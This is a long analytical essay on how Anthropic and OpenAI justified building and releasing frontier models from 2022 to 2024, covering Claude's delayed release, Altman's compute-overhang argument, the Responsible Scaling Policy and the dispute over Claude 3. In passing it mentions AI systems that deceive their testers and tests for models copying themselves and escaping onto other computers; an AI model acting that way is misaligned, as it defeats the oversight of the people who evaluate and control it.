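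The sentences about Claude describe a past decision, not a commitment to hold back later models until rivals caught up. Anthropic also did not promise anywhere in *Core views* to train smaller models than its competitors or to release models later than they did. It did say it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later, it issued the first version of these commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

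The rule on publication also had a large exception for methods of making models more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic published these, though it acknowledged that they were often economically valuable. A LessWrong reader found this inconsistent, since such methods had probably made Claude worth holding back. The same reader pointed to Hyena, a design from a Stanford laboratory for processing long texts with much less computing. Its developers credited research into the internal workings of models, a field in which Anthropic published. An Anthropic employee answered that the company treated no area as automatically safe to publish, weighed each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up progress, and sent difficult cases to a formal review.

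Keeping capabilities research private is weak evidence that Anthropic was motivated by safety, because a company with no interest in safety would also hide its best methods from competitors. In 2018, Karpathy had given OpenAI a competitive argument for publishing less. Secrecy does have a drawback for a company, since many researchers want to publish. Amodei was also already in the habit of keeping research private at OpenAI, which makes a purely commercial explanation less likely. But the best-known sentence about restraint in *Core views* is about not publishing this research, which was the easiest form of restraint for Anthropic.

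The founders had not always practised this restraint either. In early 2020, while still at OpenAI, several of them published the *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing, data and size. In late 2024, Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that fewer than ten people had "driven forward the whole field" by realising what scale could do. *Core views* lists the scaling laws and GPT-3 among its reasons to expect rapid progress. It does not say whether publishing them was a mistake, although Anthropic by then avoided publishing that kind of work. This omission is a weakness, because the founders had clearly changed their practice and could easily have explained why.

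### Claude before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, months after Anthropic had trained Claude. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic had delayed Claude's release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". He thought Anthropic could arguably have had ChatGPT's success itself, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences". More than six months passed between Claude's training in the spring of 2022 and its release in March 2023, but he may have been counting from when Claude was ready to sell.

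Anthropic's decision in the summer of 2022 to hold back a chatbot that might have made it famous is its best result on the test of cost. The sacrifice must have seemed smaller at the time than it does now, since few people expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. Waiting also protected a young company from embarrassment if the model misbehaved. It was still a sacrifice, because a start-up that needs money for computing has a strong reason to show investors what it has.

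If Anthropic delayed Claude to avoid starting a race, it made sense to release it once ChatGPT had started one, because the release would then add less to the pressure on other developers. But a rule against starting a race restrains only the leading company, which is free to release its model as soon as a rival comes close.

Whether the delay slowed anything down is uncertain. One reader replying to Anthropic on LessWrong guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another answered that this could be true and Anthropic could still deserve credit. That reader ranked the options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, showing it off in public, and selling it amid publicity. Nobody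 in the discussion produced a document to support the guess about ChatGPT. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) makes the broader claim that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. If either claim is right, Anthropic contributed to the race simply by building Claude, and holding back the release could undo only part of that.

Anthropic also paid for research on *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the work had no commercial use for three or four years and that Anthropic published the results anyway. In CSET's scheme, spending on interpretable models is the weakest kind of costly signal, because it may eventually pay for itself. Amodei said that interpretability also often attracted recruits, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down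 why they had chosen Anthropic. Sutskever had seen a similar recruiting benefit in OpenAI's openness in 2016.

### "Near the front of the pack"

Some people heard a stronger promise than the one in *Core views*. In the replies to Anthropic on LessWrong, a commenter paraphrased an unnamed employee as saying that the company wanted to stay "near the front of the pack" so that its research remained relevant, but not at the actual front, to avoid speeding up the race. This fits *Core views*, which says the research needs models close to the frontier and treats speeding up the field as a harm. The release of Claude fitted the remark less well, since a "smaller" gap suggested that Claude was still somewhat better than anything the public could use. The commenter suggested that other companies might already have had equally good models in private.

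A remark like this can influence a researcher choosing an employer or a donor choosing where to invest, even though it does not bind a company. Claims about what Anthropic had told its early investors came out mainly during the dispute over Claude 3 in March 2024.

Anthropic gave prospective investors a quite different account in 2023, according to company documents that TechCrunch obtained and reported on that April, a month after *Core views*. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which quotes the report, Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned a "frontier model", provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. This would require spending $1 billion over 18 months, and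 Anthropic estimated that training the model would take about 10²⁵ calculations. It told investors that such models could begin to "automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models in 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The planned model conflicts less with *Core views* than it first appears to. Anthropic's forecast of a thousandfold increase in computing over five years implies an eightfold increase in 18 months. Capability has no agreed unit, but if "ten times" meant roughly ten times the computing, Claude-Next would only have kept pace with the field. A company that wanted to stay near the front would have needed a similar model.

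The claim about an uncatchable lead is much harder to reconcile. If the leaders of 2025–26 would stay ahead permanently, a company that deliberately stayed just behind them would soon be irrelevant, and so would its safety research. Every developer who believed this would have reason to hurry, and the races Anthropic had warned about a month earlier begin this way. Anthropic could have argued that a permanent lead would do less harm if a careful developer held it, but it did not make that argument in *Core views*. Fundraisers do exaggerate, and investors are a different audience from safety researchers, but Anthropic could hardly have learned enough in a month to explain the difference.

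The forecast also looks doubtful now. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting security flaws, eight months after Anthropic first had those models.

When Anthropic announced in May 2023 that it had raised $450 million from Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce and others, it wrote that it "was founded to build AI products that people can rely on" and to do research on the opportunities and risks of AI. In *Core views* it had called the need for safety research on frontier systems a major reason for its existence. The two accounts are compatible, but Anthropic ordered its purposes differently for different readers.

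### The missing paragraph on incentives

*Core views* warns that competition could lead companies and countries to deploy AI they cannot trust. Anthropic conceded that its work might bias its forecasts, but it did not discuss how its own need for revenue might affect its decisions. Several of the first readers to reply on LessWrong noticed this omission. One wanted the company to address the race explicitly and worried about its incentive to stay competitive, especially in selling products. Another accepted that large models were expensive and the money had to come from somewhere, but thought the result was still a faster race and wanted Anthropic to make slowing it down one of its top priorities.

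The reader who was worried about competition gave the best reply. Start-ups normally build the most advanced system they can, generate excitement about it and rush it to market, but Anthropic had built such a system and had "not rushed to product" when it could have. That is better evidence than a paragraph about incentives, which any company can write.

But this evidence is from 2022, before ChatGPT had shown how much money there was to make and before Anthropic sought $5 billion. The reader who had wanted the race slowed agreed that Anthropic had shown admirable restraint, but feared that "even a very admirably executed company may not be sufficient". In February 2026 Amodei admitted that Anthropic was struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

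## OpenAI, 2022–early 2024: releasing early so that society can adapt

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and soon argued that people should get early, weak versions of powerful AI so that they have time to adapt. Altman made the case in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, one month after Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment.

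### Learning from weak systems

Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan for AGI in the abstract. OpenAI would instead release a system, watch what people did with it, correct what went wrong and then release a stronger one. Lawmakers and the public would see the technology for themselves, and could write rules and adjust the economy "while the stakes are relatively low". Above all, he wanted developers to have more than one chance to get AGI right.

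OpenAI's releases fit this account. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so it must have had GPT-4 by mid-September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT on a weaker model.

Gradual release works best for faults that weak and strong systems share. For example, users soon found that ChatGPT invented facts, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. Gradual release works less well for dangers that appear only once a system can, say, deceive the people testing it. After years of harmless models, people might even become less careful.

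Competitors also respond to a release, often faster than lawmakers do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who testified beside Altman in May 2023, told senators that a battle over search engines had forced Google's parent company to rush out products and "de-emphasize safety" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

### The case for starting soon

These arguments don't explain why OpenAI started so early, since it could have released models in equally small steps beginning in 2030. Altman argued for an early start in a footnote to the essay. He distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how fast AI then improves to something far beyond human ability, which people in the field call the *takeoff*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff.

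He gave two reasons why AGI arriving early could make a slow takeoff more likely or safer. Coordination seemed easier if AGI came early, and the takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang". The journalist Lovely explains the second reason in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the cheaper and more plentiful computing power becomes, and developers can use all of it to improve the system once AGI exists. If the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power anyone can assemble, further improvement has to wait for more chips.

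Suppose, for example, that a dangerous system needs 1,000 times as much computing as today's largest training run, and that the computing available for a single run doubles every year.

| What happens | Time until the dangerous system | Largest growth in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers always use all the computing available | 10 years | 2-fold |
| Developers stop for five years, and chips improve as fast as before | 10 years | 64-fold |
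| Developers stop for five years, and chips improve half as fast meanwhile | 12.5 years | 11-fold |

In the second case, available computing power is 32 times higher when the pause ends and 64 times higher a year later. If developers catch up within that year, they go through six doublings at once, so the pause has gained no time and society has lost five years of slightly better models it could have learned from.

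The third case is less favourable to Altman's argument. Chips improve partly because AI companies buy them, so a pause in AI would probably slow the chip industry too. If available computing doubled only every two years during the pause, it would be about 5.7 times higher at the end, so the jump would be much smaller, and the world would gain two and a half years. By Lovely's figures, the value of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had risen by more than 9,940% since OpenAI's founding, which suggests that AI demand mattered a great deal. A popular product like ChatGPT uses up idle chips but also gives manufacturers a reason to make more.

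A longer defence of the same position, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, concedes that AGI would be safer if it came later with an equally slow takeoff, because people would have the same time during the takeoff and more time before it. Building AGI early is therefore safer only if it makes a slow takeoff more likely. So the argument gives no reason to hurry if governments or companies can stop chips from accumulating during a delay.

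The essay also defends the claim about coordination, arguing that an early AGI would more likely come from the few Western companies then leading the field, and that these might find it easier to agree on safety than whoever replaced them. That is plausible, but the companies would have to want an agreement, and in early 2023 they were rushing to compete with ChatGPT.

### Restraint, at some point

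Altman also described several kinds of restraint in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought it important that developers submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later that year. He added that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before starting to train a system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing used for new models. He wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and insight for major governments into the largest runs. He also expected that developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

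These limits partly conflict with the overhang argument. If developers agree to use less computing power than they could, unused chips accumulate, and anyone who breaks the agreement can make the sudden jump that Altman feared. The two ideas are compatible if the slowdown is short, enforceable, and late enough that researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. Limiting the supply of chips as well would reduce the conflict further.

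Critics also noticed that OpenAI promised restraint only in the future. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined an oil company that has no regrets about its past, plans no change now, and promises to handle climate change superbly at some unspecified later date. He worried that profits would lead such a company to keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that would never arrive. Altman did write that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing models, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. He did not say how anyone would measure this or who would decide.

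### Washington and Beijing

Altman was more specific when he testified to the Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers, and independent experts would check the results. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt.

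Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", though IBM's representative opposed a new agency. Altman also wanted international rules, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He admitted this sounded naive, but he thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because few companies made competitive chips and Washington had power over them.

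China was already part of this discussion. Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman that no international arrangement would work without "the China part of it", and Altman replied that the controls needed to have global effect. Altman had said in his opening statement that powerful AI must be developed with democratic values in mind, and that "US leadership is critical". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* he had warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do as much harm as a misaligned machine. Both statements were single sentences in long texts about other things, but he made the contest with authoritarian states the main subject of an op-ed in July 2024.

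On 10 June, less than four weeks after the hearing, Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that China's science ministry and the city government support. He said that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that making advanced AI safe would require "the best minds from around the world", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* quotes his hope that Chinese researchers would "make great contributions here". Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) describes his call for international standards that all countries would help to write, for ways to verify that developers were building AI safely, and for researchers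 to share technical work on safety while respecting intellectual property.

Speakers have obvious reasons to praise Chinese researchers in Beijing and American leadership in the Senate. But Altman chose to go on the record in Beijing weeks after US senators had asked him about China, and he treated Chinese scientists as people who could help make AI safe. His two speeches do not contradict each other, since a country can lead in a technology and still cooperate on its safety.

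### Up to seven trillion dollars

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman wanted to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Fortune (2024) calculated that this was 13 times the value of all the chips sold worldwide in 2023. He was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates. Quartz describes a plan to build factories that existing chipmakers would run, with OpenAI as a significant customer. The aim was to end OpenAI's shortage of chips. Altman had told the senators that he would love it if people used ChatGPT less, "cause we don't have enough GPUs" (graphics chips).

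Lovely immediately pointed out that Altman had argued a year earlier for building AGI soon because computing power was still scarce, but now wanted to make it plentiful. Lovely thought that more chips would bring AGI sooner and speed up the takeoff, "without any necessary increase in understanding" of how to make it safe. He doubted that Altman would ever raise $7 trillion, but even 1% of that would nearly double annual world spending on chip-making equipment.

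The best reply is that an overhang consists of unused computing power. If developers use each new chip as soon as it is made, no surplus builds up, and the models improve steadily in public view. Chip factories also take years to build, so the supply could not jump overnight. On this view, it would be dangerous for chips to get cheaper for twenty years while nobody tried to build AGI, and Altman's plan would help prevent that.

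The reply is right about idle chips, but it doesn't show that takeoff would be slow. If the new factories in the invented example let available computing quadruple every year instead of doubling, and developers use all of it, the thousandfold increase takes five years instead of ten. No overhang forms, but institutions have half as long to adapt, and the whole argument was meant to give them more time. A company with millions of chips answering customers' questions can also switch them to training, or to running a vast number of copies of its first AGI.

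The plan fits even less well with the limit on computing growth that Altman had said might become important. Anyone who spends trillions of dollars on chip factories needs buyers for the chips, and OpenAI would have promised to be one of the largest. An agreement to slow down would have left it paying for chips it could not use.

Altman remained interested in chips after the report, predicting in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*) that computing power would be "the currency of the future". OpenAI unveiled its own chip for running models in June 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). In an interview with Colossus that year, Altman discussed a plan to build a gigawatt of new computing capacity every week, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

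### New evidence or convenience?

The timing of events supports gradual release as a real motive more than it supports the overhang argument. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version. It later called that decision "outsized caution" and attributed it to the belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden breakthrough. But Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the staged release already followed the gradual approach, according to The Decoder. If Brundage is right, OpenAI had this rationale more than three years before ChatGPT made it profitable, and its later account makes it look more opportunistic than it was. Altman published the overhang argument when OpenAI already had a hit product and Microsoft's money, so it may have been a reason for the launch or a justification found afterwards.

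The overhang argument is also weak because it favours building AGI now whatever the supply of chips. If chips are scarce, the takeoff would be slow, and if they are plentiful, waiting would only add to the surplus. But Altman never rested the whole case on overhangs, and the benefits of learning from weak systems do not depend on them.

OpenAI made a sacrifice when it tested GPT-4 for half a year while rivals were catching up, but not when it released ChatGPT early. In August 2023 Fortune put OpenAI's revenue at a reported $80 million a month, after a loss of $540 million the year before. Licensing would have burdened OpenAI, but also any competitor large enough to threaten it. In late May 2023, within weeks of asking for licences in Washington, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe, where regulators were preparing a law that would have held companies accountable for how people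 used their systems. At his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, he warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025).

In 2023, OpenAI also pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) found that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account. OpenAI was short of chips for everything at the time, so keeping the pledge would have required putting the team's research ahead of other work.

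OpenAI has acknowledged some of its changes of position but not others. In another footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that its original thinking about openness had been wrong and that it no longer believed it should release everything. That is unusually frank for a company, but it slightly oversimplifies the history, since Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open as AGI approached. The chip plan came with no comparable correction. Lovely ended his article by asking Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs. In October 2025 OpenAI added a notice to the top of *Planning for AGI and beyond* saying that part of it was out of date, but the notice refers only to the company's legal structure.

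## Anthropic, 2023–2024: Claude 3 and the "race to the top"

While Altman was looking for investors in chip factories, Anthropic was finishing Claude 3, its first model to outscore GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. Anthropic had argued in *Core views* that it should build such models because safety research needs them. A company can study a model without selling it, but Anthropic argued that it should also compete in the market because a successful company can get its rivals to copy its safety practices.

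### How the race is supposed to work

Amodei described the "race to the top" on the Lex Fridman Podcast as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Amodei compared AI companies to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. The market rewards companies that take risks and punishes careful ones, and he wanted to change those incentives so that the dilemma disappeared. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief and a co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was to show "in business that a safer technology makes more money".

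The argument has three steps, and each can fail:

1. Anthropic adopts a safety practice and still sells its models well. The practice must therefore be cheap enough for a company to bear while its rivals do without it.
2. Customers and staff reward Anthropic for the practice. They have to be able to tell that it is real, and care enough to change supplier or employer.
3. Rivals lose business or researchers and copy the practice. Copying must cost them less than winning people back some other way, such as cutting prices, and they must copy the substance as well as the name.

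Suppose a safeguard costs 2% of revenue, and customers who provide 10% of a rival's revenue would prefer a supplier that has it. If Anthropic's model is as good as the rival's, most of those customers may leave, and the rival saves money by copying the safeguard. If Anthropic's model is so much weaker that only one in ten of them would switch, the rival loses 1% of its revenue and is better off without the safeguard. Anthropic therefore has to stay near the front for rivals to copy it. It may not have to lead, since a slightly weaker model at a lower price could also draw customers away.

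By the same arithmetic, if a halt in training costs a third of revenue, hardly any plausible number of disappointed customers would persuade a rival to adopt it. A race to the top can spread cheap precautions, but expensive ones probably need a law. Amodei seems to have seen this, because he told Perrigo he hoped Anthropic's example would eventually inspire binding regulation.

Amodei told an interviewer that he regards Anthropic's safety research as a public good and shares it openly, according to Fortune (2025). Sharing the research makes it easier for other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which the "race to the top" depends on, but Anthropic loses some of the advantage it hopes to win because a practice that everyone has adopted no longer attracts customers to it.

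### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic wanted others to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy more than any of its other practices. The first version, issued on 19 September 2023, dealt only with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

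| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too weak or unreliable to add much risk; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves, and the industry's existing good practice for releases |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows a low-level ability to act on its own | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat and that states can defeat only at significant expense; no release until world-class experts have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model |
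| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this level before training any ASL-3 model | Also to be defined |

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet these standards. It would test for the next level each time a model's *effective compute* grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to produce the same model without improved training methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round could then reach at most about four times the warning level by the next, leaving a 1.5-fold margin before the dangerous level.

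If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the danger. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and resume training. Otherwise, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic did not say who would do this analysis, although a great deal of revenue might depend on the result. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, acknowledged that when a company both releases models and tests them, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*. Partly for this reason, the board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

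In the policy, Anthropic also refused to relax its safeguards merely because another company's model was already dangerous, since that would lead to a race to the bottom. (According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it dropped this refusal when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.) The exception was an extreme emergency. Anthropic could loosen the rules substantially, after consulting governments, if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it.

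In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) explained that it might change a company's incentives, because a laboratory that cannot train its next model until it has solved a safety problem will put its best people on that problem. Anthropic hoped that if all the frontier laboratories adopted such rules, competition would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems". Unlike Clark's bet on customers, this works even if no customer cares about safety, which makes it more convincing in one way. But it depends on every company being strict with itself when its own tests show a safety problem.

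### The investors

Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also promised that its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause. A pause would therefore have interrupted its growth but not its current sales. It assured customers in the announcement that the policy would not disrupt its products.

Those partners soon became much more important. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had put $500 million into Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022. Google invested $300 million about three months later, according to dates readers recalled in comments on *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*. On 25 September 2023, in its next announcement after the policy, Anthropic said Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Google committed up to $2 billion more that October, and Amazon paid the last $2.75 billion of its investment on 27 March 2024,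 three weeks after the release of Claude 3.

A $4 billion investment takes longer than six days to negotiate, so Anthropic must have been finishing the policy and the Amazon deal at the same time. The timing could mean that Amazon found the promise to pause acceptable, or that Anthropic wanted its limits in writing before a large investor arrived.

### How far ahead Claude 3 was

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In launch text reprinted by AIwire (2024), Anthropic described Opus, the largest, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and better than its peers on most common tests. Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it a "really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since GPT-4's release. Opus led GPT-4 only narrowly on a broad test of academic knowledge, 86.8% to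 86.4%, but Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, a hands-on review, called the models "the real deal".

The comparison flattered Claude because Anthropic had mostly used the original GPT-4's scores from March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for it. When one researcher collected the published results, GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test for which both had scores. By Willison's figures, Opus also cost 1.5 times as much as GPT-4 Turbo for input text and 2.5 times as much for output. Yet several people who had dismissed Opus because of its scores changed their minds after using it for a day or two, particularly for programming.

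Claude 3 was about as capable as the best public model and somewhat better for some purposes. It came out a year after OpenAI's first GPT-4. Perrigo's description of it as "by some measures the most capable" seems right.

### What Anthropic had promised

Some people who followed Anthropic closely were dismayed because they believed it had promised never to do this. The most prominent was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors. According to critics of the company in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong discussion, he had understood from Amodei that there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

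The writer Gwern Branwen then described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He had understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its research but release only "second-best models", and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. Another participant remembered people at or close to Anthropic saying that it would not advance the state of the art.

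Amodei had taken a similar but weaker position in public. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of technology, he said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, he said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that followed ChatGPT, but that once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

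Evan Hubinger, who led a team at Anthropic that looked for flaws in its safety plans, answered the critics. He had known the company's senior staff since before he joined, and said he had "basically never heard of" such a commitment until Claude 3 came out. He said staff used to talk about wanting to think carefully about when to release models, but it had always been clear to him that they were discussing strategy and not making a commitment. He attributed the belief to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. One critic offered to bet against that explanation. Another said a different employee had confidently told him that the idea was widespread in 2022, and Hubinger replied that this misdescribed what the employee had said.

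Another reader in the same discussion found the belief implausible, arguing that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would not hold back for long in a fast-moving field, whatever its leaders had said or meant. Someone who disagreed replied that Anthropic was founded before the boom, when such restraint still looked possible.

Anthropic almost certainly did not break a written promise. Its critics searched for one and conceded that they could not find it. *Core views* contains none, and the Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to surpass every competitor as long as its safeguards kept pace with its models' capabilities. *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) placed the new models at ASL-2, a level for which the safeguards already existed.

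It is much less clear whether Amodei made a promise in private. Moskovitz and Branwen came away from separate conversations with the same understanding, which makes a simple mishearing less likely. But Branwen wrote down his recollection about seventeen months later, when he already knew of Moskovitz's, and people easily remember a stated intention as a promise. Branwen also noted that the first two versions of Claude had been weaker than GPT-4, as the supposed policy required. This is poor evidence of a promise, because Anthropic may have been unable to build anything better.

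Even if the promise was real, Claude 3 may not have broken it. The word "meaningfully" allows for a model roughly level with GPT-4 Turbo. The critics answered that Anthropic had advertised Claude 3 as the leader, and that no one can hold a company to such a promise if it may disown its advertising. Their reply is fair because rivals and investors respond to claims of a lead as well as to actual leads.

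A participant in the discussion distinguished three possibilities: Anthropic's staff had spread the belief, had known about it and let it stand because it helped them, or had not realised how common it was. The last is compatible with everything Hubinger wrote, but it can't explain what happened after March 2024, when Anthropic certainly knew. Weeks later, participants were still complaining that Anthropic had not said what its policy had been or now was.

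### Did rivals copy the policy?

Amodei told CFR that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that "within a few months" the other companies all followed. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Both companies, like Anthropic, described dangerous abilities in advance and linked them to safeguards. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to a text by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reproduced on Longterm Wiki.

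The order of events fits other companies copying Anthropic, but it also fits a common cause. The idea did not originate at Anthropic, which thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for "originating and spearheading" the framework and for helping to write Anthropic's version. The British government was also asking for such policies in the autumn of 2023, before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was "heartened" by this. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that shared pressure from regulators could have produced similar policies without any race to the top. Anthropic probably still made a difference. A government can more easily ask for a policy when one company has already written one, and Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) listed being "exportable" among its aims.

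If OpenAI did copy Anthropic, it did so in December 2023, when Claude 2 was plainly weaker than GPT-4 and Anthropic was the smallest of the frontier companies. The best evidence for the race to the top therefore predates Claude 3, and it suggests that a company can set an example without having the best model. It gives little support to the claim that competition for customers pushes rivals to copy safety practices, since OpenAI was losing little business to Anthropic in 2023. Pressure more likely came from researchers and officials. By 2025 Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI and Google among business customers on some measures, as Fortune reported, but those customers may have chosen it because they wanted a good programming tool, not because of its safety practices.

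The rivals' safety policies were all voluntary. Each company wrote its own thresholds, ran or commissioned its own tests and judged the results. *We Read Every Lab's Safety Plan So You Don't Have To* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's procedure for a model that reaches an alert threshold, which requires internal councils to review and approve a response plan but doesn't commit the company to any particular response. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that it was not a bad thing for companies to publish such policies, but that the process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" unless governments set the thresholds.

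The policies still had some value before any law backed them. Employees could cite them in arguments with their managers, and outsiders could see when a company changed its rules. But the policies are an easy test of the race to the top, because a company whose models are all below the threshold gives up nothing by promising to stop at it.

### Did the race get faster?

A company that must stay near the front so that others will copy it also gives its rivals a reason to move faster. *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3, a New Trio of Multimodal Models* immediately concluded that, with three companies now selling models of GPT-4's class, there was pressure to build a better one. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. TIME's *The Leadership Brief* (2024) called Anthropic's release its "latest broadside" in a race that Amodei had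 feared might end badly.

OpenAI must have started work on GPT-4o long before it saw Claude 3, so Claude 3 could at most have affected the day of the launch. *Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an earlier launch could do harm. If OpenAI brings a model forward by three months, it can't cut back on training, because it needs a model that beats Claude. It is more likely to shorten product development or the testing for dangerous behaviour. Shorter testing would probably not have been catastrophic with the models of 2024, but it could become a habit that lasts until models are dangerous.

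The essay nevertheless favors Anthropic. Its author thought Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI hurry, and estimated the effect at three months at worst if rivals learned technical tricks from it. The author also doubted that OpenAI would have written a scaling policy without Anthropic, though ARC Evals might have persuaded it to anyway. The author still saw a risk that OpenAI might put less into safety research over the years than it would have with a comfortable lead.

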